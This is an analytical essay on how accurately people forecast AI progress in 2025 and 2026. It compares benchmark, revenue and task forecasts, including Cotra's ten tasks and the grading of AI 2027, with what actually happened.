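Readers also need to know exactly what panellists were asked. In one round, they chose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had presented the results as the probability of each scenario, when panellists had been asked which scenario would best match reality. Someone could think the slow scenario was the closest of the three and still expect reality to be quite different. According to the commenter, the institute agreed to correct the wording.

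### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

The survey Cotra entered had 421 participants. The newsletter AI Digest recruited them mainly through its readers and on X. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column below, which is not from Epoch AI's analysis, shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median participant expected.

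| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

The forecasts were good overall. The median forecast was too high for one kind of programming and too low for cybersecurity, so participants did not simply misjudge how fast AI was improving. That would have put the shares all above 100% or all below it. The OSWorld figure is less reliable than the others because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

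Participants did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion in December, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

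People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that the two groups can agree about future scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Cotra came third out of 421 people, which is some evidence of skill, but luck could have played a large part with so many participants and only five related benchmarks and a few other questions.

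### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra chose ten tasks, including the two standards for game design described earlier. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. On 13 August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

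| Domain | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
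| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent game | Clearly not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad result was clear, because several AI systems got full marks in July. The others were harder to judge. Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra considered close to a child's time. On the party, Fable answered that an AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it, while Sol answered that this was unlikely. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable answered at first that AI had made a suitable four-minute film, but the best examples the models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

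The meaning of the prediction about AI writing a journal paper became less clear as it started to come true. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with computer-checked proofs. Cotra felt that AI had met the prediction "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly about the mathematics. But the task was to write a paper, and several people told her that the models couldn't yet explain their results well enough.

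Her score depends heavily on these judgements. If the year had ended in August, her average Brier score would have been 0.10 with the party and the visual novel counted as done but not the paper, and 0.28 with only the paper counted. Someone who said 50% for every task would have scored 0.25, so the verdicts on these three tasks could put her well ahead of that person or slightly behind.

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was far ahead of schedule, the two game categories were a little ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on time. She added that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

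Cotra had to revise her software forecast much sooner. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by December was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Although she had defined her software forecast more precisely than the birthday party one, it may never be possible to score the original or the new figure properly, because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable.

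### AI 2027 and a year of bold claims

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating all programming early in 2027 and becoming far more capable than people by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would stretch to about 32, and the events the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected them to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead, because it thought growth in computing power would slow.

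The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, with a median of 84%, but the group averaged within each category first because it considered computing power less informative than what AI could do. This method is also sensible when answers are correlated, since seven similar predictions provide much less information than seven different ones.

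Results differed by category. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, though mainly because the group had overestimated the speedup at the start. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. Progress on this measure was therefore either about on schedule or well behind, depending on which version counts as the forecast.

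These grades cover only 2025. By August 2026 the group's expected dates had become slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Taylor reviewed 12 public predictions about 2025 and found that nine had overestimated AI, including one that AI would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. She graded only one as fully correct, Marcus's forecast about his own ten tasks. One of her own predictions was wrong because she had underestimated how well models would handle a word puzzle.

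Taylor's review is a useful check on commentators, but poor evidence about forecasters in general. She collected whatever predictions she came across, and she warns that people who make striking claims about the near future tend to expect the most from AI. Marking predictions true or false also misrepresents some forecasts given as probabilities. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous unsolved math problem with a $1 million reward. Taylor marked this false, although the forecast gave a 40% chance of failure. Its Brier score was 0.36, which is poor but much better than the 1.00 that someone certain of success would have received.

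### AI as a forecaster

Forecasting is itself a cognitive task, and people have predicted when AI will match the best human forecasters. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

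Cowen was much closer, though AI had not quite caught up on every test. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, found that Metaculus's professional forecasters still had a small lead over bots in its spring tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that experts think it is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

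The difference fits the argument about checkable tasks. An ordinary forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, so developers can give a model old news, ask it about events that have since happened, and use its mistakes to improve it. A conditional forecast is much harder to check, because no one sees what would have happened if the election had gone the other way.

### Where forecasts were too slow and too fast

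If forecasters misjudged only the general pace of AI, they should be wrong in the same direction in every domain in a given year. If they misjudged how uneven progress is, the same domains should advance faster than forecast each year, while the same others advance more slowly. The table combines the surveys, Cotra's tasks and the grading of *AI 2027*.

| Domain | Forecasts from 2022 | Forecasts for 2025 | Forecasts for 2026 |
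|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Too slow | About right | Too slow |
| Software | – | Mixed, some too fast | Too slow |
| Cybersecurity | – | Too slow | – |
| Revenue | – | Too slow | Probably too slow |
| Logistics and video | – | – | About right |
| Speeding up AI research | – | Too fast | – |
| Public concern about AI | – | Too fast | – |

A combination of the two explanations probably fits best: AI as a whole moved faster in 2026 than most people expected, and mathematics and software gained the most. The errors for 2025 go in both directions, so a general misjudgement of pace can't explain them. Forecasts for software were often too fast in 2025 and then much too slow in 2026, so forecasters don't have a fixed bias about each domain either.

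People seem to underestimate what AI can do, but their forecasts of its effects on the world have missed in both directions. They overestimated public concern and the speedup of AI research, but appear to have underestimated revenue, one of the clearest effects. Cotra forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. By July, Wiblin thought that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were heading for more than $200 billion.

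AI can also complete a task earlier than forecast because the forecaster chose one that was too easy. By the end of 2025, AI had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, but nobody had seen it organise a party from start to finish. Cotra had given the easier task in each domain an 80% chance. Her results can't show whether mathematics improved faster than logistics or whether the Olympiad problem was just easier. Forecasting tasks at several levels of difficulty in each domain would help distinguish these explanations.

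Messy office work is missing from the table because almost no one has scored forecasts about it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), a writer there made three such forecasts about his own work. He gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding a complex interactive website by the end of 2026, a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from data he supplied, and a 10% chance of moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. If the outcomes are independent, these forecasts imply about a 77% chance that AI fails at all three, so three failures would be weak evidence about his judgement. He gave AI even odds of doing each task by dates between late 2027 and early 2029, and his forecasts will be much easier to assess by then.
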